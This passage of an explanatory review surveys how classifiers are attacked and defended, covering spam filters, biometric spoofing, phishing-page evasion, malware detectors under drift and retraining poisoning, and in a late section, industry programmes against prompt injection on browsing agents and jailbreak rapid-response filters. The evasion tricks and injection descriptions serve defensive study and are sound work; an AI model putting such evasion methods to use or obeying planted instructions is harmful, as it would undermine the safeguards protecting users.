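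Because of these results, testers were expected to use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen more published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. This shows that designers can try in good faith to break their own defence and still miss an attack that works. It doesn't show that every defence of the period would have failed, because the thirteen illustrated a range of strategies and were not a random sample.

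Some evaluations still simulate attacks that are too weak. Fenaux and colleagues found that existing tests of transfer attacks built the attacks only on undefended surrogate models, which could understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found that training language-model agents to resist manipulation failed to prevent sophisticated attacks.

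Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Language models have since weakened that claim. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences on their own. One AI agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research. A stronger model broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%).

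Those figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what an automated tester can do now, because models have since become much better at programming and security work. A designer can add such a tester to the simulation at little cost, but if it finds nothing, a more capable attacker might still succeed.

### When a failed attack is informative

A failed attack is better evidence of security if the simulated attacker had every advantage and used them all. In the 2013 PDF test, the attacker had the complete classifier but used it only to choose which harmless file to copy. Biggio and Roli argue that designers should test competing systems under the same worst-case assumptions, because resistance to an attack designed for a different classifier is weak evidence of resistance to a stronger attack.

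The attack also has to account for the defence. An attack that only lowers the classifier's score will often produce strange inputs, so a rule that rejects unfamiliar inputs will appear to work well. In a fair test, the attacker lowers the score while keeping the inputs close to the training examples.

Biggio and Roli describe a rejection rule of this kind in the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. The rule stopped attacks that changed an image slightly. With larger changes, the system extracted features that were indistinguishable from those of the object the attacker had chosen, although the altered images still looked nothing like it. If the researchers had tested only small changes, they would have overrated the defence.

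The designer should therefore keep increasing the attack strength until performance collapses. An attacker who can change every feature without limit can turn any malicious sample into an exact copy of a legitimate one, so the detection rate must fall to about the false-alarm rate. If the curve levels off well above that, the search is failing. For the six-word filter with its weights multiplied by 10, the gradient attack would show 100% detection even with all six words open to change. That figure can't be right, because the attacker could produce an email with only "meeting" and "thesis", which the filter accepts. For malware, this check may require dropping the condition that the altered file still works, since the check is meant to test the search.

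The designer should use several attacks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a gradient attack, a random search that uses only scores, and an attack on a surrogate. A sample counts as missed if any of them succeeds. Suppose the gradient attack works on 30 of 100 malicious files and the random search on 40, with 10 files in common. The attacker can evade the detector with 60 files, so the average success rate of 35% would greatly understate the risk. The attacks should also aim for mistakes that the detector makes with high confidence. According to Biggio and Roli, several defences that withstood attacks making only the smallest changes needed for an error later failed against attacks that pushed samples further past the decision boundary.

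A classifier that withstands the simulated attacks may still have a weakness that nobody has found. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert could make changes that their random search would never find.

### Certified robustness

A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no permitted change to an input can alter its label. For the six-word filter, simple arithmetic shows that no single change can get the email with all four spam words past the original filter, and that no three changes can get it past the hardened one. The greedy attack is optimal on a linear filter, so simulating it gives the same answer here as the proof.

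The strongest attack found gives an upper limit on a classifier's worst-case performance, and a certificate, which is a proven guarantee, gives a lower limit. For neural networks, the two limits usually don't match. If the best attack leaves a detector catching 70% of malicious inputs and the designer can certify 45%, the true worst case lies between the two.

One way to obtain certificates for a large network is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes a vote among the labels that the network gives them. A small change to the input can shift the votes only slightly, so a large majority can't be overturned. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p (more than half) of noisy copies gets the winning label, no change shorter than

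σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these values. If an attacker changes them all equally, the certificate covers a change of about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 in each value. The attacks that Fenaux and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 could change every value by up to 8 levels. They note that defences with proofs, including smoothing and formal verification (which checks mathematically what a network can output for a set of inputs), are often impractical because they need so much computation.

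A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the original label was correct. If a detector already accepts a malicious file, the certificate only guarantees that it will keep accepting slightly altered versions. The guarantee covers only changes within the permitted set, which is a serious limitation for malware because an attacker can often change far more bytes than that without breaking the program.

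## What happens when real attackers do something else?

Even a simulated attack that searches perfectly can mislead the designer, because the adversary model may not match real attackers. The model may allow changes that nobody can make, which can lead the designer to add unnecessary protection. It may also leave out changes that attackers prefer, and a more thorough search will not find them.

### Fakes that people actually made

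In the 2014 login experiment, the simulated impostors had a perfect replica of one trait, and the system accepted about 70% of those with a replica fingerprint. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues had already checked the perfect-replica assumption against real spoofing attacks in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (2012). They confirmed that an impostor could beat a two-trait system by faking one trait, but found that the assumption "can be too pessimistic".

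In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues measured how far off the assumed attack was. Their fake fingerprints came from the 2009 and 2011 editions of LivDet, a contest in detecting fakes. To make such a fake, the user presses a finger into a soft material, and the forger fills the mould with a substance such as gelatin or latex. The fake faces were photographs and wearable masks.

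The researchers described a fake's similarity score as a mixture:

S_fake = αS_genuine + (1 − α)S_impostor.

S_genuine is a score drawn from genuine users, S_impostor is one drawn from impostors who present their own finger or face, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. If α is always 1, the fake is a perfect replica. If it is always 0, the fake gives the impostor no advantage. Fitting the mixture to the real fakes gave these values:

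| Fake | Average α | Chance that α is above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fingerprint in alginate, or in silicone (2009) | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Fingerprint in gelatin | 0.23 | 12% |
| Fingerprint in latex, or in silicone (2011) | 0.40 | 36% |
| Mask, or photo taken without the user's help | 0.38 | 0.01% |
| Photo taken with the user's help, two collections | 0.78 and 0.91 | 90% and 99% |

The perfect-replica assumption is therefore roughly right for a good photograph, at least with the face matchers of the time, but much too pessimistic for a moulded fingerprint. This weakens the 2014 experiment's most alarming result, which came from the replica fingerprint.

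The average α can also be misleading. Masks and latex fingerprints have almost the same average, but the latex scores vary much more. Some latex fakes therefore score close to the real finger, and an impostor who can make several fakes needs only one like that.

Biggio and colleagues then tested ways of combining the two scores on fakes that had played no part in fitting the model. The fingerprints came from LivDet 2015 and included three materials missing from the earlier data: Ecoflex, Body Double and Play-Doh. The faces included photographs with holes cut for blinking eyes, and videos played on a mobile device. The researchers set each rule to reject 2% of genuine users. The table gives the share of impostors accepted, with simulated attacks based on the most effective of the earlier fakes:

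| Rule for combining the scores | Real fake fingerprints | Simulated fingerprints | Real fake faces | Simulated faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood ratio, as in 2014 | 38% | 42% | 3% | 52% |
| The same, hardened against perfect replicas | 50% | 47% | 4% | 55% |
| The same, hardened against the most effective earlier fakes | 32% | 36% | 3% | 43% |
| SVM hardened against the most effective earlier fakes | 18% | 25% | 19% | 31% |
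| Multiply the two scores, no training | 23% | 31% | 5% | 38% |

The simulation's estimate of the danger was close for fake fingerprints but much too high for fake faces. Hardening the system against perfect replicas seems to have made it worse, since the hardened rule accepted more impostors using real fakes than the unhardened rule did.

The best method also differs between simulated and real fakes. When half of all impostors use no fake, a quarter fake a fingerprint and a quarter fake a face, the hardened SVM does best against the simulated fakes, accepting 14.0% of these impostors compared with 17.1% for simple multiplication. Against the real fakes, multiplication accepts 7.1% and the SVM 9.3%. The results varied a lot between runs, so this ranking is uncertain, but a designer would have gained little from the hardening here.

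The new fingerprint fakes had an average α of 0.32, between gelatin and latex, so the unfamiliar materials didn't produce an unusually strong attack. Biggio and colleagues also simulated fakes ranging from useless to perfect, and the results for the physical fakes almost always fell inside the predicted range. They take this as evidence that the method can predict unseen attacks. But a range that wide would contain the results for almost any fake, so it is more useful for setting limits on an attack's effect than for predicting it.

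These tests measured how well a fake matches the user. They don't show how well a separate detector, trained to tell skin from known fake materials, would detect fakes made from a new material.

### Lists of features and working programs

A forger can at least try to make any fake the designer imagines, but a malware author can't always carry out a simulated attack, because the simulation can produce lists of features that no working program has. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, accepts gradient attacks on expert-designed features only if the attacker can then make the same changes in practice.

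Training on impossible attacks can do harm. Suppose a PDF detector adds 4 points if the file contains a script, 1 if it has no text and 1 if it has only one page, and labels the file malicious if the total is 3 or more. The designer simulates an attacker who can change any one feature, finds that removing the script defeats the detector, and hardens it by giving each feature 2 points instead.

| What the attacker does | Original score | Hardened score |
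| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Removes the script | −1 | 1 |
| Adds text | 2 | 1 |
| Adds text and pages | 1 | −1 |

A real attacker gains nothing by removing the script if the malware needs it to work. But the attacker can easily add text and pages, and only the hardened detector misses the altered malware.

Simulating a stronger attacker does not solve this. To withstand any two changes, each feature alone would have to be worth at least 3 points, for a total of 9, but this detector has only 6 to distribute. If the designer constrains the simulation so that the script has to stay, however, the original weights are already good enough.

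*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong et al., 2019) studied this problem in PDF malware. Training a detector against simulated changes to feature lists gave only limited protection against working attacks when the detector examined a file's structure, but was effective when it examined the content. Both kinds of detector became more robust when the simulation accounted for features that attackers can't change without breaking the malware.

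In 2023 Dyrmishi and colleagues compared classifiers trained on unrealistic attacks with classifiers trained on realistic ones, in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Unrealistic attacks sometimes protected a classifier as well as realistic ones did, and sometimes helped only a little. A designer therefore can't know how well training on unrealistic attacks has worked without testing the classifier on realistic ones.

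Unrealistic training is safe in one case, when the simulated changes include everything a real attacker can do and the classifier withstands all of them. The simulated changes that no real attacker can make then only reduce accuracy and add computation.

In intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients and many features depend on one another. It argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are a more practical threat. The 2026 test in which a random forest collapsed is an example of an impractical attack, since its simulated attacker could change a number that real attackers can't directly choose.

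However, a simulated attack can reveal a real weakness even if its method is unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues accept that someone attacking Gmail's file-type classifier might try random byte changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients, but they assume the search would otherwise be much the same. The gradient mainly shows which bytes are worth changing, and an attacker who finds those bytes by trial and error exploits the same flaw.

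### How phishers get past detectors

Some security practitioners think researchers study the wrong attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) recall people from industry saying at a 2022 seminar that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of a real attack that used gradients.

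They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites, such as fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data.

The researchers examined 100 of the evasive pages and tried to infer what the phishers had done. Their counts include 25 pages with a restyled company name, 23 with a blurred logo, 20 with cropping and 13 with no logo. Some pages combined several tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces these counts. Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques are decades old.

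This is good evidence that simple tricks can make a commercial detector uncertain, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more advanced. The sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would leave out any attack that the detector confidently misclassified. We also can't tell from a page why a phisher blurred a logo. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

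They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their expertise. Counting queries, as Lowd and Meek did for spam, would therefore rank these two attacks in the wrong order if the goal is to measure how soon an attack arrives.

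A phishing page must also fool a person, which most simulations ignore. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and half saw pages altered to evade detectors. Typing errors made pages easier to recognise as fake, but extra images at the foot of the page, a visible password and a new background image made no clear difference.

A new background changes far more pixels than a typing error, so the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of what the phisher gives up. A simulation that allows only changes too small to see would exclude new backgrounds. People spotted the evasive pages from the security company more easily than ordinary phishing pages, which suggests that those phishers gave something up to get past the filter.

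Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the largest comparison of simple and computed tricks in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected about 451,000 real phishing pages and studied detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands. Two of them, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, look for a known brand's logo and check whether the web address belongs to that brand. PhishIntention also checks whether the page asks for login details.

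The researchers copied the pages of 110 brands, altered the logos and gave the copies misspelled web addresses. The detectors caught these shares:

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | 24% |
| Resized | 61% | 21% |
| Small computed changes, five methods | 59% | 21% |
| Capital and small letters swapped | 36% | 11% |
| Blurred | 32% | 9% |
| Removed | 11% | 1% |

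Removing the logo did far more damage than any of the computed attacks, but resizing, also a simple change, had about the same effect as they did. Ji and colleagues did not check whether the altered pages still fooled people, and a page without a logo may well fool fewer.

Ji and colleagues also reviewed 6,000 real pages that the detectors had missed, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For Phishpedia, 74% of the misses involved a visible difference, and in 19% the logo was out of date. The remaining 26% had logos that looked right but didn't match closely enough. They suggest that some phishers may be adjusting images to stay below the detection threshold. Ordinary differences in image quality could have the same effect, so it's still unclear whether phishers compute their attacks.

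### Moving to an unprotected channel

All these tricks still change something that the detector examines. Image spam was a bigger departure because it put the advertisement in a picture, which left no advertising text for a text filter to detect. Even if a text filter in 2005 had a security evaluation curve that stayed flat at 100%, and a certificate guaranteeing this whatever words the spammer hid or added, it would have missed such an advertisement.

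Phishers use a similar tactic against detectors that examine web pages. *Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022) describes pages that show their phishing content only after the visitor solves a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The detector receives an almost empty page, so hardening the detector against changes to logos or text does not help.

Biggio and Roli use a distinction, made famous by Donald Rumsfeld, between known unknowns and unknown unknowns. A known unknown is a question the designer knows to ask but can't yet answer, such as which words a spammer will change. An unknown unknown is a question the designer hasn't thought of. Simulation can handle known unknowns because the designer can try many possible answers. Biggio and Roli concede that unknown unknowns are unpredictable and remain a "primary open issue".

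The boundary between known unknowns and unknown unknowns depends partly on how carefully the designer looks. Anyone listing the parts of an email in 2004 would have included attachments, and some spam already contained images. A designer who considers everything a message can carry, not just what the classifier reads, can turn some unknown unknowns into known unknowns.

For the rest, Biggio and Roli suggest that classifiers should detect unfamiliar inputs and refer them to a person when necessary. The security company's detector did roughly this with its 9,000 uncertain pages, which required about 300 manual checks a day. But a classifier can only detect what is unfamiliar in the features it measures. A text filter would not flag an image spam email as unfamiliar if the body contained ordinary words.

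Simulation can still remove the cheapest attacks, and a designer can add new ones as they appear. This helps because attackers look for the cheapest route, but only up to a point. Suppose changing words costs a spammer $1 per thousand emails and sending images costs $3. If hardening the text filter raises the cost of changing words to $2, the spammer pays $1 more. If it raises that cost to $10, the spammer switches to images and pays only $2 more than at the start. Raising the cost of changing words above $3 therefore achieves nothing more until the designer also makes images more expensive.

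Covering what attackers actually use can take little work. When Ji and colleagues added 103 newer logo images to Phishpedia's list of about 3,000, the share of phishing pages it caught, among brands already on its list, rose from 74% to 88%. This gain of about 14 percentage points is larger than the 9-point drop that computed attacks caused in the separate test with altered logos.

Giving a detector more logos doesn't help when the page has none. Some of the 100 pages from July 2022 already had no logo, yet *TraceScope* (2026) found that detectors based on appearance still caught at most about 12% of such pages. TraceScope's own detector, which also examines a page's behaviour and the scripts it loads, caught 56%.

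## How should simulation and reaction be combined after deployment?

Once a classifier is in use, the designer can learn from real attacks which tricks the simulation left out. Simulation then lets the designer prepare for variants of those tricks before attackers try them. Together, the two cycles form one loop:

1. Simulate attacks on the classifier and harden it.
2. Record how well it does on ordinary data and against each simulated attack, then release it.
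3. Monitor what it accepts as well as what it blocks.
4. Collect and label examples of new attacks.
5. Work out what the attacker changed, and write a program that makes the same kind of change to other inputs.
6. Retrain on the new examples, their variants and fresh versions of the older simulated attacks.
7. Repeat the tests from step 2, release the repaired classifier and keep the new attack in the simulation.

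Suppose users of the six-word filter report spam that contains "pi11s". A designer who only reacts adds "pi11s" to the vocabulary, and the spammer switches to "p1lls". In the combined loop, the designer writes a program that replaces letters in any spam word with similar-looking digits, then tests the new spellings against the filter. The designer finds that dozens of other spellings also get through and adds a feature for words that mix letters and digits.

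### Finding the attacks that get through

The third step is difficult because victims don't report every successful evasion. Decoys, also called honeypots, collect attacks without relying on these reports. A mail provider can publish addresses that belong to nobody, so that any message sent to them is almost certainly spam. A network operator can connect a computer that has no legitimate use and record whoever tries to break in. Decoys provide new examples quickly, and the examples need almost no manual labelling. They work best against attackers who try every target they can find, and will usually miss someone who writes to one chosen victim. An attacker who recognises a decoy can also avoid it, or send it ordinary-looking mail so that the filter learns to block words common in legitimate mail.

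Drift detectors look for inputs that differ from the training data. One of them, CADE, uses a neural network to place files of the same class close together, then measures how far a new file lies from the centre of each class. Leaving out a fixed scaling constant, its score for a class is

|d − m| / m,

where d is the file's distance from the centre and m is the median distance for training files of that class. The file's overall score is the lowest of its class scores, so a file counts as unfamiliar only if it fits no class.

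Suppose m is 2 for legitimate files and 3 for malware. A new kind of malware at distances of 8 and 9 from the two centres scores 3 and 2, so its overall score is 2 and an analyst would probably inspect it. If its author alters it until it lies 2.5 from the legitimate centre, the overall score drops to at most 0.25. Drift detection therefore works best against attackers who don't imitate legitimate files.

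Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied attackers who must get past both a classifier and a drift detector. In most of their experiments, analysts inspected the month's 500 most unfamiliar files, out of about 6,200 Windows files or 4,100 Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier accepted the malware and the file stayed out of those 500. Some changes that fooled the classifier did not work well against the drift detector, so adding the detector gives some extra protection.

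Retraining on the unfamiliar files also gives attackers an opportunity to poison the training data. In Yang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker makes an unusual alteration to harmless programs and uploads them to a service that supplies training data. Analysts correctly label these programs harmless, so checking the labels doesn't prevent the attack. The retrained classifier may then learn that the alteration is a sign of a harmless program and accept malware that contains it.

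Human review is the most reliable way to label a new attack, but it is scarce. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on Android malware detection, cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store and that an average company can review 80 samples a day. Both estimates are several years old, but at those rates a company could review less than 1% of the apps.

Designers usually send reviewers the inputs that the classifier is least sure about. This is efficient for retraining, but it leaves out attacks that the classifier accepts with confidence. Reviewing a random sample of accepted inputs can catch these attacks, but only if they are common. If 1% of accepted apps are malicious, reviewers who check 80 at random a day will find about one every day or two. If 0.01% are malicious, they will find about one every four months.

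Sethi and colleagues point out that most research on drift treats every change in the data alike, whether or not an attacker caused it. Retraining on recent apps may be enough if legitimate apps have started using a new programming interface, but if malware authors have started copying code from legitimate apps, the designer should also simulate what they will copy next.

### What retraining does to a hardened classifier

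Retraining on recent data keeps a classifier accurate as software changes, but it can undo its hardening against attacks. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Android malware in *REPLICANT*. Their simulated attacker adds pieces of code from harmless apps to malware without breaking the malicious part. It learns which pieces to add through reinforcement learning, a method that improves a program's choices by rewarding success.

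To harden a detector, the researchers trained a new attacker against it, added the successful attacks to the training data, and repeated this 15 times. They then compared five ways of maintaining detectors over three years. Monthly retraining used 400 apps each time, chosen because the detector was unsure about them. Of the two simulated attackers, one had full access to a detector and the other saw only its labels.

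| Maintenance | F1 over time (best is 100) | Attack success, full access | Attack success, labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening once, then monthly retraining with new simulated attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

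Without retraining, hardened detectors became almost as inaccurate as unhardened ones. Retraining restored their accuracy but let about a fifth of the attacks through. When each monthly update also included new simulated attacks, the detectors kept nearly all of the accuracy gained from retraining and the resistance to attacks gained from hardening. Their ordinary performance was less than one point lower than with retraining alone.

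Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of one classifier helps an attacker beat its retrained successor. In the second row it clearly did, since an attacker who saw only labels still succeeded 88.5% of the time after three years of monthly retraining, down from 93.9%. In a separate test, an attacker who practised on a detector trained on data from a different year than the target's succeeded 96.6% of the time, the same as when the years matched. Retraining on newer data therefore doesn't necessarily force the attacker to start the search again.

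The 0.6% and 0.8% figures are too optimistic as predictions because the attackers in this comparison kept the methods they had learned from the original training period. In another test, an attacker with full access succeeded 9.9% of the time against detectors that the researchers had hardened but not updated.

New tools helped attackers much more. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the available code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3%. This is the best evidence so far that the loop needs real attacks as well as simulated ones. Simulating the old pieces every month will not help much if the designer doesn't learn which new ones attackers are using.

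The same conflict appears in Windows malware. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, updated a detector each month with 500 labelled files and tested it on the following month's malware. Between 27% and 50% of the malware families in each month had not appeared in the month before, so the detector needed updating. The researchers attacked it both by shifting the numbers that represent a file and by rewriting the program without changing what it does.

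Without hardening, the first attack always succeeded and the second succeeded 13% of the time. Training on either attack cut that attack's success rate to about 3–5% but did not reliably protect against the other. Detectors hardened against rewritten programs still failed every time when the attacker shifted the numbers. A designer who adds simulated attacks to each update therefore has to include every kind of attack that matters.

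Hardening also wears off as a detector ages. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested seven kinds of classifier on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Accuracy under attack fell further as the gap between the training year and the test year grew. In several tests it fell faster than ordinary accuracy, so the detectors' general decline doesn't explain the whole drop. Retraining on all the data collected so far recovered only part of the loss, probably because the old apps still in the training set diluted what the classifier could learn from new ones.

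Those attacks changed lists of features, and nobody checked whether a working app could have the changed lists. In the tests that the paper checked for attack failure, one of the two attack methods also failed completely, mainly because rounding its changes to valid values removed most of them. The paper rightly does not treat this failure as evidence of security.

*McNdroid* (2026), which presents a collection of Android malware spanning 12 years, also finds that methods designed to adapt to long-term change have difficulty doing so. Three years of monthly updates may therefore be an easier test than a detector's whole period of use.

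### A contest with both tests

The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition of 2025 scored detectors on both deliberate evasion and change over time. Entrants trained on apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested the detectors on apps from 2020 to 2022. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, describe the detector that won the main evasion test and report these results:

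| Detector | Malware caught, no attack | After 100 changes to features | After changes to the apps | F1 over time (best is 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepTrust | 78% | 20% | 78% | 0.78 |
| SecSVM | 75% | 5% | 12% | 0.77 |
| SVM-CB | 75% | 2% | 5% | 0.76 |
| DREBIN | 77% | 0% | 4% | 0.79 |
| C-PCT | 60% | 0.2% | 36% | 0.62 |

DREBIN, an ordinary linear SVM, lost the least performance over time but detected no malware under the strongest attack on features. DeepTrust, which passes each app through a sequence of neural networks hardened to different degrees, lost almost as little and was far better at resisting both feature attacks and modified apps. Hardening a detector against evasion therefore doesn't have to make it lose performance faster over time. The result for modified apps comes from the designers' own test, since DeepTrust didn't compete in that part of the contest.

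SecSVM spreads the weights more evenly, as the hardened six-word filter does. Its F1 over time was about 0.02 lower than DREBIN's, but it performed modestly better under attack. SVM-CB limits the weights of features that are unstable over time. It performed slightly worse than DREBIN over time, although limiting those weights should have helped, and it was only a little more resistant to attacks.

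The contest shows how detectors age, but not how repeated updates affect them. Even the winner missed four out of five malicious apps when the attacker could change 100 features.

### Continuing programmes at AI companies

Developers of AI agents now run a similar loop to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Like a classifier, the agent has to distinguish its user's instructions from those planted by an attacker, though it does more than classify.

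The most detailed public account is OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The model sends a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model can revise the draft and retest it several times before settling on an attack. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so the model has an advantage over real attackers.

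When the attacker finds a new type of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it and looks for weaknesses in the surrounding safeguards, such as monitoring. After one such discovery, the company retrained the agent and had released the new version to all Atlas users by December 2025. It also copies techniques it sees real attackers use into the simulation.

OpenAI reports that its automated attacker found strategies missing from both its human testing and outside reports, which is good evidence that automated search adds something to human testing. But the article doesn't give repair times or success rates before and after retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

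Google DeepMind similarly runs a set of adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Google DeepMind (2025) says that defending against these attacks takes "constant vigilance" and several layers of protection. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), which covers Gemini in Google's office software, likewise says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem a company can solve and then leave behind.

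Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much a designer can learn from a single example of a jailbreak, an attack that gets a language model to help with a dangerous task. They gave a language model one example of each type of jailbreak, had it write many similar ones, and trained a filter on the results. Attacks of the same types became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and attacks that differed more from the examples became more than 15 times less likely.

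This is the most useful form of the loop's fifth step, since a small repair team can cover many variants without waiting for attackers to use them. But the designer has to notice the first example, and the experiment didn't test this because it started afterward. It also used prepared attacks, so it doesn't show how long a person would need to find a new type of jailbreak after the repair.

### Cheaper attacks and cheaper simulation

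Machine learning has reduced the work of searching for attacks, partly because an attacker can now learn a general method and reuse it. Xu and colleagues' 2016 program started a new search for every PDF and took about five minutes per file. Once trained, McFadden and colleagues' attacker needed an average of 7.4 queries per app and succeeded 78.8% of the time within 20 queries. This average covers 1,764 combinations of practice detector and target detector, and in many of them the two detectors used different designs or features.

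Attacks developed against the practice detector succeeded 43.3% of the time when copied unchanged to the target. The attacker's advantage thus came largely from knowing how to adapt an attack, and blocking the files it has already produced does not remove that knowledge.

Query limits also give less protection against such an attacker, because the training happens beforehand on the attacker's own copy of a detector, where the service can't limit it. If a service allows 100 queries a day, an attacker who needs 9,000, as in one of Lowd and Meek's spam tests, has to wait three months, while one who spends at most 20 on each app can work on five apps a day.

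Designers can use the same methods, and Li and colleagues measured what this costs. The figures are for one monthly update, using a single graphics card and 30 parallel processes for the attacks that rewrite programs:

| Training data for the update | Time | Success of program-rewriting attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No simulated attacks | 0.24 hours | 13% |
| Attacks on recent malware | 0.76 hours | 5.1% |
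| Attacks on recent and older malware | 18.40 hours | 3.2% |

Attacking the recent malware took about half an hour and provided most of the protection. Attacking the older malware as well took almost 18 hours more and reduced the attack's success by only about two percentage points. It also cut detection of ordinary malware by 32–44%, so attacking only the recent malware was better overall. For attacks that shifted the numbers, however, including the older malware was worth the extra time, and the whole update took only about an hour.

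Labelling may now take longer than simulation. At 80 reviews a day, an average company would need more than six days to label the 500 files for one update. That rate is an old estimate, but even a much faster team would spend longer on the labels than the computer spends on the attacks. Language models can save some of this work by writing variants of an attack that someone has already identified, but someone still has to find the first example among the files that the detector has accepted.

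It is unclear whether designers or attackers gain more when searching for attacks becomes easier. The designer can inspect the classifier, query it without limit and use the results before release. The attacker needs only one method that works and can choose tools that the designer didn't simulate. OpenAI expects its automated attacker to become more capable as language models improve, but outside attackers can use better models too.

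### Dividing the effort

The illustrative model of search time and repair time can help a designer decide what to work on next. Repair time is the time until someone notices the attack plus the time needed to fix the classifier. Suppose attackers search for 5 days to beat a spam filter, its users report a new attack within half a day, and the fix takes two days. Suppose also that attackers search for 30 days to beat a malware detector, and its designer needs 60 days to notice an attack and two days to fix the detector.

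| Change | Time spam filter is beaten | Time malware detector is beaten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 67% |
| Fix twice as fast | 23% | 67% |
| Notice twice as fast | 31% | 52% |
| Make the search twice as long | 20% | 51% |

Faster fixes and more hardening help the spam team about equally, so the team should compare what each costs. The malware team would gain almost nothing from faster retraining, so it should choose between hardening and better ways to notice attacks, such as decoys and random reviews.

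This calculation assumes that harm builds up for as long as an attack works. If most of the harm comes from the first success, faster repair doesn't help and may increase the total harm. In the model's original example, making repairs four times as fast roughly doubled the number of successful attacks a year, because each attacker started searching again sooner. Making the search four times as long halved that number.

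A reasonable rule is therefore to start with the severity of a single success:

- If one success could cause irreversible harm, put most of the effort into simulation before release, and add safeguards that still work when the classifier fails. If simulated attackers keep succeeding, delay the release or remove the dangerous function.
- If one success is tolerable but attacks are hard to see, harden the classifier and improve monitoring before trying to speed up repairs.
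- If attacks are visible and cause little harm at first, rely mainly on quick repairs, and simulate variants of each new attack before releasing the fix.
- If attacks are visible but repairs are slow, for example because customers install updates late, put more effort into hardening each release.

The balance between simulation and reaction can change as the designer learns more. A new decoy may reveal attacks that had gone unnoticed for months, which makes quick repairs more useful. The designer can also switch off defences against attacks that have stopped, as Katz and Livshits proposed. In their simulations, a computer could usually work out in under two and a half minutes which signatures to keep checking, and could restore a disabled signature in time to prevent mass exploitation when an attack returned. That approach suits attacks that are easy to see and do little harm at first. If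 a filter's first failure could do irreversible harm, the designer should keep the old defence even if nobody has tried the attack for years.
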